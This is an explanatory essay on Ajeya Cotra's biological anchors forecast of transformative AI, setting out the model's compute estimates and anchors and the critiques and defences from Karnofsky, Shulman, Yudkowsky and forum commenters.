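# Critiques of the Biological Anchors Forecast of Transformative AI, and the Replies

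## How the biological anchors model arrives at a date

The biological anchors model is a method for forecasting when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), circulated the model in 2020 as a draft report of more than 200 pages. She used quantities from biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then estimated when somebody could afford it. Her result is a probability for each year of the century, with a median of about 2050. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, ranks the model as the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s, and critics have disputed nearly every number in it.

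### The question and its two halves

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks when an AI project will be able to obtain the computation needed to train a single transformative model, which is a narrower question than when TAI will arrive. She counts a model as transformative if running many copies of it would raise the rate of economic growth roughly tenfold, from about 3% a year to about 30%. She pictures either a close substitute for any given human worker or an automated scientist that can do the hardest parts of research.

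Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report, suggests reading the resulting date as a soft upper bound, meaning that the true date will probably, but not certainly, be earlier. This is because training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build AI, and someone may find a more efficient one. The guide also explains why the model focuses on computation, or "compute". Many of the algorithms behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough compute to run them. Compute also has a standard unit, which data and ideas lack: the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication.

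The model has two halves. The first, the only one that draws on biology, is the training compute requirement, meaning the FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. The second is affordability, meaning how much compute a project could buy in a given year and how far algorithmic progress would have reduced that requirement by then.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra relied on a 2020 report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith to estimate the brain's computation. As she cites it, the human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each fires 0.1 to 2 times a second, giving 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ firing events per second. Converting these events to FLOP requires a further judgement about how much arithmetic each one is equivalent to. Cotra's figure for a mouse (10¹² synapses, 10¹² FLOP per second) implies one FLOP per second for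 each synapse. Her central estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

Cotra then multiplies by ten, because human designers in 2020 seemed unlikely to match the brain's efficiency. A transformative model would therefore run on about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, which for a language model means three or four words of text. Using this unit prevents a machine that runs a thousand times faster than a person from looking a thousand times bigger. Cotra is very unsure of the factor of ten, and she allows for an error of about three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) in either direction.

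The next step is to estimate the size of the network in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In typical architectures, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time data passes through the network. Cotra estimates that 0.1 to 10 passes per subjective second would be enough, based on several rough checks. Synapses fire at about that rate, and people speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4, and react to events in a quarter to a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Engineers would presumably aim for the low end, because smaller networks need less data, and Cotra settles on a ratio of about 30. That puts the centre of her distribution at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, somewhat fewer than her count of synapses in the brain.

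Larger networks need more examples to learn from. Cotra assumes that the number of training samples follows a scaling law, K × Pᵅ, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants that she estimates from theory and from existing systems. In one worked example she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so that ten times the parameters call for about six times the samples. The whole requirement is then a product:

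training FLOP = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that one sample lasts. More exactly, H is how much data the model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model helped or hurt its performance. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the discussion of horizons in AI back to this definition. The horizon might be the length of one sentence for a network that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, but it could be years for a network that must learn to run a company, unless some shortcut exists.

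Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and the report's best-known critic, quotes round figures of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and 10¹³ samples. If each sample lasts H seconds, the training run needs 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H, or 10²⁹ × H, FLOP. With a horizon of one second, that is 10²⁹ FLOP. With a horizon of a thousand seconds, about 17 minutes, it is 10³², and with a horizon of one year, about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, it is 3 × 10³⁶. Changing only the horizon from one second to one year therefore raises the training requirement by more than seven orders of magnitude.

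Cotra also applied the formula to a smaller case, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters. (Her printed formula has 10¹¹ parameters, but only 3 × 10⁹ gives her total.) The result is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she calls an optimistic price for 2020, the training would cost $200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it. This is little more than a consistency check, since many other theories would also have predicted that no such model existed in 2020.

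### The six anchors

The formula does not specify the horizon, and there are other ways to estimate FLOP from biology. Cotra therefore uses six hypotheses, which she calls biological anchors, and gives each a probability distribution and a weight.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of compute | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain running from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
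| Neural network, short horizon | The formula, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The formula, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes and H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The formula, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The formula, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
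| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor allows | – | 10% |

Some later summaries give different figures. Epoch AI, for instance, swaps the weights of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors and puts their medians at 10³² and 10³⁷. Yudkowsky's round numbers are also lower than Cotra's medians, by factors of about 3, 10 and 30 respectively at the middle of each horizon range (32 seconds, just under nine hours, and one year).

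The three neural-network anchors differ only in their horizon, and together they carry 65% of the weight. The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, so P drops from 3 × 10¹⁴ to 7.5 × 10⁸. The rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes that build large brains, not over the brains directly, and researchers might manage something similar. Cotra doubts they could do it soon. If so few parameters were enough, training the game-learning model would have cost only two or three million dollars, and she counts the fact that no such model exists as substantial evidence against the anchor.

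The lifetime anchor does not use the formula. It starts from the computation a brain performs in 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. This was only ten times what DeepMind had already used for AlphaStar, its program for playing the strategy game StarCraft. Cotra raises the median by a factor of a thousand, to 10²⁷, a step she describes as somewhat arbitrary. She gives three reasons for adjusting upward. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 on text that would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read, yet it was still far from transformative. Babies may also start with knowledge that evolution supplied, such as a feel for faces or for how objects move. And Paul Christiano, one of the advisers Cotra consulted, briefly compared technologies with their natural counterparts and found that human products tend to cost a thousand to a hundred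 thousand times more to make.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons, about 600 million years or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation going on in nervous systems at any one moment. She assumes an average population of 10²¹ ancestors, with the average ancestor about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm that she estimates performs 10⁴ FLOP per second. That gives 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

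Before weighting the distributions, Cotra also adjusts them because some, above all the lifetime one, give significant probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020. She argues that if 10²³ FLOP (AlphaStar's total, at a cost of about $1 million) had been enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic effect. She therefore sets the probability below 10²³ FLOP to zero and applies a discount that fades out between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, barely changes the others, and raises the lifetime median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

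Cotra sets the weights by judgment rather than calculation, and she acknowledges that they rest on intuitive priors that differ from person to person. She first puts a 90% chance on the evolution anchor's compute, or less, being enough. She then puts 80% on the long-horizon anchor or something cheaper, 35% on the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors combined, and 30% on the medium-horizon anchor, which she thinks is the most likely. This leaves 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor. She thinks someone could defend a figure as low as one third instead of her 80%, and 25% instead of her 10% for "none of these". The cumulative weight, counted from the cheapest anchor up, passes one half within the medium-horizon anchor, so the midpoint of the forecast depends heavily on when a run of very roughly 10³⁴ FLOP becomes affordable.

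### When somebody could pay for it

In 2020 nobody could. At 10¹⁷ FLOP to the dollar, the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world produced in a year. The medium-horizon median would have cost three thousand times as much again. Cotra lets three trends close the gap, which Epoch AI summarises as follows:

- The price of compute halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after a total fall of six orders of magnitude.
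- Spending on the largest training run climbs fast until 2025 and then doubles every two years, until a single run costs 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project are the precedent.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, an estimate that rests mainly on a study of image-recognition systems. This trend has a ceiling too, and the ceiling differs from anchor to anchor.

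Suppose that by 2035 the price of computation has halved six times, a factor of 64, and that better algorithms have cut the amount required tenfold. The short-horizon run would then cost about $156 billion. One per cent of American GDP, Cotra's spending ceiling, was a little over $200 billion in 2020, so the run would fit under it, although spending might not have climbed that far by then.

For each year, the model compares the supply of training compute with the amount a transformative model would need. Supply is a single best guess, calculated by multiplying the dollars somebody would spend by the FLOP a dollar buys. The amount needed is given by the weighted mixture of anchors, which shifts towards lower values as algorithms improve. The share of the mixture below the supply figure is the probability that a transformative training run is affordable in that year. Holden Karnofsky, who then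 co-led Open Philanthropy, tells lay readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that they can roughly treat this as the probability that TAI exists by then.

### Turning orders of magnitude into years

Most disputes about the model come down to a claim that some input is wrong by so many factors of ten. To find out what such an error does to the date, it helps to merge the three trends into one quantity, effective compute. This is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, then after t years it has grown by gᵗ. Setting gᵗ equal to 10 gives the time that one order of magnitude takes:

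years per order of magnitude = 1 / log₁₀(g)

Growing by an order of magnitude takes 1.8 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 0.97 years at 10.7-fold growth. Cotra's central trends for the years after 2025 are slower than either. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, spending doubles every two years, and algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 2.5 years. Until one of these trends reaches its ceiling, together they produce 1.3 doublings a year, which is about 2.5-fold growth, or 2.6 years per order of magnitude.

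At Cotra's later pace, effective compute would take about 18 years to grow by the seven orders of magnitude that separate the short-horizon and long-horizon medians. It would take less than 13 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 7 at 10.7-fold. The disagreement about horizons therefore affects the forecast date much less if effective compute grows quickly.

An error in the estimate of the brain's computation is compounded in the training run. If a transformative model needs ten times the FLOP per second that Cotra supposed, it also has ten times the parameters and so needs more data. She notes that one order of magnitude in model size becomes about two in training compute. At her later pace, that delays the date by about five years. A tenfold error in the horizon length changes training compute by only a factor of ten.

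### The dates, and the inputs Cotra studied least

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review of the report, gives the model's output as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. She gave a 10% chance that training TAI requires more compute than the evolution anchor allows, and the model assumes that TAI would not arrive before 2100 in that case. She calls that assumption somewhat conservative. It accounts for about half of the roughly 20% chance that TAI does not arrive by 2100. The rest covers cases where one of the anchors is right but no one can carry out the training run this century.

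In the post announcing the report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra wrote that she had worked mostly on the structure of the framework, that the estimates were "very much in flux" and that many inputs "aren't pinned down well". She asked readers not to share the charts on social media. In the report, she names the effective horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. She was this uncertain even though she had thought harder about the three neural-network anchors than about the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors.

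Cotra "spent the least time thinking about" the evolution anchor. She believed that researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly obvious ways, such as using smaller populations and a cleaner signal of which animals did well, and that this was a reason to lower the figure. She still left it at 10⁴¹, a choice she describes as a fudge, partly to keep the report simple and partly because she might have undercounted the computation in early animals. The choice probably has little effect on the midpoint, since the anchor has a tenth of the weight and its median is more than six orders of magnitude above that of the medium-horizon anchor. A lower figure would mainly raise the chance of TAI in the later decades of the century.

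## The defenders' case: a rough bound on the date

Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that the model was the biggest influence on his view of when TAI would arrive, apart from opinions he took on trust. He also agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of it. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he explains to sceptical readers how he could hold both views. He thinks the model can show which dates would be surprising and which probabilities would be hard to defend, but can't identify the most likely year.

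### Why an unlikely route can still limit the date

Karnofsky makes large concessions. He thinks TAI will almost certainly not come from one enormous training run in which a model learns the hardest human tasks by trial and error. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first and to attract money, attention and data from their users. Later systems would take on broader work, until some combination of them could automate enough of science to be transformative.

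He also doubts that compute is the only major obstacle. A model that learns by trial and error needs an environment where it can attempt the task a huge number of times, and building one for something like scientific research may be prohibitively hard. Some tasks may not be learnable this way at all. But a breakthrough in algorithms, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could make the giant training run unnecessary. Cotra's model leaves out factors that Karnofsky considers almost certain to matter, whereas climate modellers try to include every major factor that could affect the temperature.

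His argument for using it anyway requires only one workable route to TAI with a known price. Once a project can afford that route, someone can build TAI that way or by any cheaper method researchers have found in the meantime. The date when the route becomes affordable is therefore a rough limit on how late TAI becomes possible. The limit fails if the route doesn't work, and Yudkowsky doubts that scaled-up neural networks would ever reach human-level intelligence.

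Karnofsky applies the argument to three dates. By 2060, on Cotra's projections, a project could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take massive computation to attempt even once. Researchers would also have had 40 years to work on the other obstacles, about the time between the Apple IIe computer and his post. By 2100, a project could afford even the evolution anchor's computation. Transformative AI by 2036 seems plausible to him but would require several uncertain things to go right. For example, long-horizon tasks would have to not matter much, and researchers would have to assemble the right data and training environments within 15 years.

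The table shows his probabilities alongside the results Cotra got from conservative, best-guess and aggressive inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects these figures.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he finds reasonable | Cotra: conservative, best guess, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | 2%, 18%, 45% |
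| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | – |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | 60%, 80%, 90% |

The model supports him well on 2100, since even the conservative inputs give better than even odds of transformative AI by then. It gives less support to his floor for 2036. He has little sympathy for anyone who goes below 10%, but Cotra's conservative inputs give 2%. He relies partly on a reason from outside the model, which is that he thinks Cotra somewhat understates the chance of an early arrival, because profitable AI products could attract investment that speeds up progress in both chips and algorithms.

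### How Cotra says to read the output

Cotra's report already contains the bounding argument. In a section on what happens if TAI comes by a different path, she writes that once her highlighted route is affordable, "it is plausible that somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route". She extends this to AI methods that no one could sensibly call descendants of modern machine learning. Her probabilities should therefore be too low if the large training run would work and she has estimated its affordability correctly. Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that her probabilities were too low.

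She also warns that the probability of being able to afford the training run is not the same as the probability of TAI. She expects the model to overstate the chance of TAI in the very near term, such as by 2025, because even if the compute were affordable by then, a few years would be too short to build datasets, test the system for robustness and satisfy regulators. She expects it to understate the chance for a date like 2075, because by then researchers would probably have found an entirely different path.

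Yet Cotra recommends treating the output as "a rough central estimate", neither especially conservative nor especially aggressive. She admits that she reached this view by mentally combining many considerations that a more transparent analysis would handle separately.

A little algebra separates two of them. Let A be the model's output for some year, the probability that the large run is affordable. Let q be the chance that TAI exists by that year if the run is affordable, and c the chance that it exists anyway, by some cheaper route, if the run is not. Then:

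P(TAI) = A × q + (1 − A) × c

In the model's median year A is one half, so P(TAI) is (q + c) / 2. That year is also the median date of TAI only if q and c add up to 1, which means a route that needs less compute must be as likely to bring TAI forward as missing data, regulation and other obstacles are to delay it. If q is 0.8 and c is 0.2, the two errors cancel. If q is 0.9 and c is 0.35, the chance of TAI by the median year is about 62%, so the year is a soft upper bound.

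Cotra's three statements are therefore compatible. The output is too high in the near term, when q and c are both small, and becomes too low later as both grow. The errors balance somewhere in between, and calling the output a central estimate means guessing that they do so near 2050. The bounding argument doesn't support that guess. If cheaper routes are the larger effect, as the argument suggests, the median date of TAI should come before the model's median.

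### The burden of proof

Karnofsky closes this gap with a further adjustment. He would be at least mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by 2060, and on most topics he translates mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%. On this topic, he thinks people who predict an extraordinary event carry a "significant though not overwhelming" burden of proof, so he lowers the figure to 50%, which makes 2060 his median. By his account, Cotra makes a similar but smaller adjustment.

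If the probability rises in a straight line from 10% in 2036 to between 60% and 65% in 2060, it reaches 50% in about 2054. The burden of proof therefore makes his median only about six years later. This adjustment depends on how much anyone should trust a startling claim, not on evidence about AI. Two people who agree on every input to Cotra's model can still disagree about the median if one of them rejects the burden.

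Karnofsky has also accepted that the burden of proof reverses for decisions about what to do, since people who expect decades of delay can easily leave themselves unprepared. He said he often acts as though TAI were 10 to 15 years away, partly because he thinks his work would have the most influence in that case.

Whether the model gives a bound or a central estimate also determines what could count against it. Astral Codex Ten now considers a date in the 2050s implausibly late, which is strong evidence against a central estimate but almost none against a soft upper bound. Karnofsky did not always treat the model as only a bound. In his Cold Takes introduction for lay readers, he recommends the method as the best available way to make a "best guess estimate" of when TAI will arrive.

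### Shulman's case for putting compute first

The researcher Carl Shulman offered a separate defence that does not depend on brains or evolution. In a comment under Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long attack on the model, he argued that anyone who forecasts AI from its inputs should give compute "pride of place" over the other two, human research effort and time. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the labour that goes into AI and its supporting software has grown by only a few. On plausible ways of dividing the credit, he said, hardware growth explains more of past progress than labour growth does. More compute also helps indirectly, because researchers can run more experiments and because algorithms that need a lot of computation become worth developing. He would still model all three inputs, but would spend the most effort on compute because it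 has changed most.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, objected that he was comparing the wrong quantities. Labour determines how fast algorithms improve, so they can keep improving even when the amount of labour stays constant. If a field employed the same hundred researchers for 30 years, its labour would not grow, but its algorithms might still improve a thousandfold. A forecaster still has to work out when algorithms and compute together will reach human level.

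Shulman answered that other evidence can separate the two contributions. He pointed to experiments that run old and new software on old and new hardware, and to shocks such as the arrival of general-purpose computing on graphics chips. He also cited data on how well compute and labour each predict the results of individual papers. In his reading, this evidence tends to show that more of the improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from hardware, though software contributes too.

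Kosoy challenged this by asking whether the search methods of older game-playing programs could match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with any reasonable advantage in compute, and whether a chatbot in the style of ELIZA, from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu, another commenter, proposed that each algorithm has an "effective compute regime", a range within which more compute improves it and beyond which the returns fall off steeply. On this view, old and new algorithms perform about equally well at small scales, and the main benefit of the new ones is that they can use much more compute. Better algorithms would then mostly keep an existing trend going.

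Kosoy replied that Xu's picture could justify biological figures as upper bounds. If people always find a good algorithm soon after the compute for it becomes available, they should match biology once they have biology's compute, or earlier if biology's algorithm is poor. But she could not see how Xu's picture justified the neural-network anchors, to which Cotra gives most of the weight. Those anchors extrapolate from current algorithms, which on Xu's account may soon reach diminishing returns and be replaced by others with quite different requirements. Xu answered that the rate of improvement from one algorithm to the next is fairly predictable. He conceded that the main difficulty is estimating how much compute TAI would need with 2020 methods.

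Paul Christiano supplied figures from chess experiments that compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern engine. Modern algorithms would have cut the compute spending needed to win that championship by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware by a factor of well over 1,000. By that measure hardware contributed more. But Christiano noted that software looks far more important if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old algorithms basically cannot scale up that far.

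Forecasting TAI looks more like the second comparison, since no system in 2020 was close to the target. Much of Kosoy's objection therefore still holds, even if Shulman is right about how to divide the credit for past progress. Shulman's argument is a good reason to model compute in more detail than anything else, but it does not show that any particular amount of compute, such as the 10³⁴ FLOP near the middle of Cotra's distribution, would be enough.

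### Whom the model was meant to persuade

Karnofsky described the report as mainly a tool for people who start from conventional wisdom, by which he meant the common intuition that TAI is nowhere close and can be ignored, rather than the views of AI experts or futurists. For these readers, the surprising result is that even very high estimates of the compute required come within reach this century. That result also mattered most to Karnofsky, who was deciding how seriously to take the possibility that this is the most important century in history.

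A user named davidad defended the model on similar but narrower grounds in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He suggested that many well-read people treat the biological quantities as minimums that AI must reach, and assume they are so distant that AI won't arrive until 2100 or later. He thought careful estimates were useful because they can persuade these people to expect AI sooner, even though he agreed with Yudkowsky that the figures are not true bounds in either direction.

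Karnofsky said the report had lengthened his timelines because it showed him that some biological arguments for an early arrival were weaker than he had thought. He also knew several people whose interpretation of it led them to median estimates of 15 years or less.

He did not claim that it should persuade everyone. He conceded that the report offers no positive argument for changing the minds of people who expect TAI soon for reasons unrelated to biology. He would mostly argue that they lack strong arguments of their own and have a burden of proof to meet.

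## Yudkowsky's case: the anchors say nothing about timing

Karnofsky and Shulman both think that estimates of computation can help forecast when TAI will arrive. Yudkowsky thinks that estimates drawn from biology can't, however careful they are. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, while Cotra writes about TAI, but the difference matters little to his argument. He presents the argument as a series of mostly imaginary conversations. A character who shares his views debates the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, an anonymous internet user in 2006 and Open Philanthropy in 2020, and accuses all three of the same mistake.

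### Three quantities and one graph

Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Someone can build AGI once the available hardware is at least as powerful as the hardware AGI requires.
2. The hardware AGI requires depends on how much the builders know about cognition and computer science. The more they know, the less they need.
3. The date therefore depends on three things: the hardware available each year, the knowledge available each year, and the amount of hardware AGI requires at each level of knowledge.
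4. Forecasters can graph only the available hardware. They have no good measure of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how much hardware each level of it would require.
5. Biology doesn't fill the gap. A brain shows roughly how much computation evolution needed, and evolution works very differently from an engineer.
6. Ignorance of either the knowledge or the hardware requirement is enough to defeat a forecast of the date.
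7. So biological estimates do not tell us when AGI will arrive.

Let H(t) be the hardware available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the hardware required at that state of knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year when H(t) ≥ R(K(t)). H(t) rises as computers improve and R(K(t)) falls as knowledge accumulates, so the two should eventually meet. Yudkowsky can therefore be confident that AGI will come while doubting that anyone can predict when. He would plan on at most two years of warning.

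He illustrates the problem with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose someone estimates that it now takes an IQ of 200 and that the smartest people have an IQ of 190. Under the law, someone will be able to destroy the world in 15 years. Even if the law were exactly true, that answer would be worthless, because the 200 is a guess. Guessing it in several ways, each with a wide margin of error, would not help. He thinks the same of Cotra's six weighted anchors and would discard the model.

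The economist Robin Hanson had raised a similar objection two decades earlier. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers' hardware does. In an exchange about that paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), Hanson pointed to researchers who blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge they still had to encode. If they were right, he wrote, there was no particular reason to expect AI's abilities to track computing power.

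Cotra's model allows for advances in knowledge through its trend of improving algorithms. Yudkowsky answered that researchers would find a different approach, rather than a more efficient way to carry out the training run she imagined. That approach would use computation differently, and quantities such as her parameter count might not apply to it. Karnofsky replied that this overstates the chance of a new approach in the near term. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had been the main source of AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade. He suspected that the field had changed approach more often before 2012 because it was making less progress.

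Premise 6 is the weakest as it stands, because ignorance comes in degrees. In the comments under Yudkowsky's dialogue, a user named ESRogs argued that the exchange rate between a machine's computation and a brain's is an ordinary quantity. A forecaster could estimate it by checking how much compute AI systems have needed to match people at various tasks, and how that amount has changed. At the later pace in Cotra's model, 2.6 years per order of magnitude, a forecast is still useful if the estimate is off by three orders of magnitude, which moves the date by about eight years, but not if it is off by 20, which moves the date by 52 years. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought that software advances could change the hardware requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude. If he is right, premise 6 holds in practice.

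The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed keeping Cotra's framework but replacing her anchors with his own probability distribution over the compute required, which the anchors inform only in part. He wants a distribution because people need one for decisions like whether to go to graduate school. Adam Shimi, who had written his own interpretation of Yudkowsky's reasoning, replied that the objection still applies. Nobody knows how to estimate the compute required, so Kokotajlo still needs evidence for his distribution.

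### The 20-watt comparison

Yudkowsky argues that comparing the brain's computation with a computer's is no better a guide to when AGI will arrive than comparing their energy use. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will also need 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. We reject the energy comparison because we know that neurons use energy to pump ions across their membranes, while chips use it to switch currents with transistors. We don't know how a brain uses its computation or how the first AGI will use its own, and he thinks comparing computation seems reasonable only because of this ignorance. He expects the details to reveal differences just as large, so he thinks we should discount the comparison now.

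He says the same about counting the computation that evolution needed to produce brains. He sees no point in comparing the totals, because people who design programs and then train them will use computation very differently from natural selection.

Karnofsky replied that he would take an energy anchor seriously if several conditions held. He would want a measure of power that excluded waste, and AI performance that rose steadily with it. Machines would need to be only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power consumption, just as they began to succeed at tasks like vision and speech recognition. They would also need to have reached insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like levels of power. And there would need to be no better measure. He evidently thinks that computation comes close to meeting these conditions. He also sees more reason to expect people to roughly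 match the brain's efficiency in using computation than in using power.

Electrical power fails most of his tests. Computers drew far more than 20 watts for decades without coming near human abilities, and extra power does not improve a program unless it is used for extra computation. The example therefore shows that matching a brain's consumption of some resource is not enough to produce intelligence, but not that all resources are equally uninformative.

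The analogy is a stronger objection to Cotra's particular numbers. Even if performance rises steadily with compute, a forecaster has to know how much compute corresponds to human ability, which requires a conversion rate between brains and machines. Small animals offer one of the few ways to check that rate. Yudkowsky's character tells Moravec in 1988 that, on Moravec's theory, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching a spider's agility and vision. Karnofsky, by contrast, includes insect-like abilities in his case for using computation as a guide. Both could be right, because they are discussing machines built more than 30 years apart, and computation might be a better guide to the abilities of neural networks than it was to those of 1988 programs.

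### Why he expects the error to run one way

The internet user in the 2006 conversation adds up the computation done by every brain that existed before modern humans. He gets about 10⁴³ operations, a hundred times Cotra's figure for evolution, and concludes that AGI is a long way off. Yudkowsky says that he dismissed such figures at the time as far too high. He had not foreseen the success of gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks by adjusting their parameters in many small steps. But he could see that rerunning evolution appealed to people who had no idea how to design a mind, and that researchers would find a way that needed less computation as soon as they learned something about how to do it.

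He generalises this by calling knowledge "a ratchet that usually only turns one way". Researchers discover methods that need less compute and rarely forget them, so the compute required by the most efficient known route to AGI keeps falling. An estimate based on 2020 methods is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for 2050, even though nobody can say which discovery will reduce the requirement.

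Yudkowsky also does not think the computation of a single brain is a minimum. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do as a long series of steps, and some tasks take far more computation in parallel. He adds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. The commenter jacob_cannell disputed this, arguing that cells copy DNA within about a factor of ten of the physical minimum energy and that neurons are also close to the minimum. Others replied that energy efficiency was irrelevant. One of them, Vaniver, gave the example of a pocket calculator, which may use more energy on each basic operation than a neuron uses to fire, but still uses less energy than a person to multiply two numbers because it needs far fewer operations.

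For people who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests using two bad anchors together: the computation evolution needed to invent brains and the computation needed to run one brain. He supposes that in 1960, researchers with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker way to AGI than to rerun evolution, which would have taken 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent has since lowered the estimate by about ten orders of magnitude, towards the computation needed to run one brain, and he expects it to fall further. He has a low opinion of this picture and prefers to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

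Kokotajlo objected that Cotra's framework already accounts for falling compute requirements, and the arithmetic partly supports him. In Yudkowsky's figures, the compute required fell by ten orders of magnitude between 1960 and 2020, which means it halved about every 1.8 years, only a little faster than the two to three years Cotra assumes. Yudkowsky would resist this use of his figures, because he thinks progress comes in jumps and warns against extrapolating the decline to get a date. But Cotra's model already includes a decline nearly as fast, so Yudkowsky's average rate is a weak objection to it.

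The ratchet shows that the requirement falls over time. To show that Cotra's date is too late, Yudkowsky must also show that the requirement falls faster than she assumes or started lower. He argues for a faster fall with two backtests, on the language model GPT-2 and on the game of Go. The ratchet doesn't help establish the starting point, which a forecaster can easily set too low by overlooking some of the computation required. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy says that Moravec did this when he counted the computation needed to run a brain but left out the computation needed to train one.

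Yudkowsky defends Moravec's omission of training compute by arguing that nobody in 1988 could have known that AI would need a separate training phase that used an enormous amount of compute. At the time, researchers wrote a chess program and ran it. Even in 2007, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 models, because there was no standard way to turn much more compute into better results. The omission is therefore understandable, but it also shows that a change of method can leave an earlier estimate much too low, as well as much too high.

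The Open Philanthropy character presses Yudkowsky on whether its estimate can be predictably too late without being an upper bound. He replies that biological estimates provide very little information about timing, and that he expects AI to arrive sooner than Cotra does for reasons unrelated to biology. He declines to name a median year but concedes that his behaviour implies one well before 2050.

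### What Moravec predicted

The other half of Yudkowsky's case is the history of earlier forecasts. By his account, Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) extrapolated from the retina to estimate that a human brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and therefore predicted AI for about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed on time, but AI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky dates the hardware to 2008, while Moravec's 2004 account, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, counts several such machines by the early 2000s, though none were available for robotics.

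Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had misread the book. Christiano traced the 2010 date to a sentence about hardware. In it, Moravec expects $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to catch up by 2030. Christiano took Moravec to expect transformative effects sometime between those dates, with wide margins of error. The essayist Gwern argued that Moravec thought the research could properly begin only once hardware was cheap. Yudkowsky answered that in 1998 Moravec may have been revising his 1988 forecast, which had come to look less likely over those ten years.

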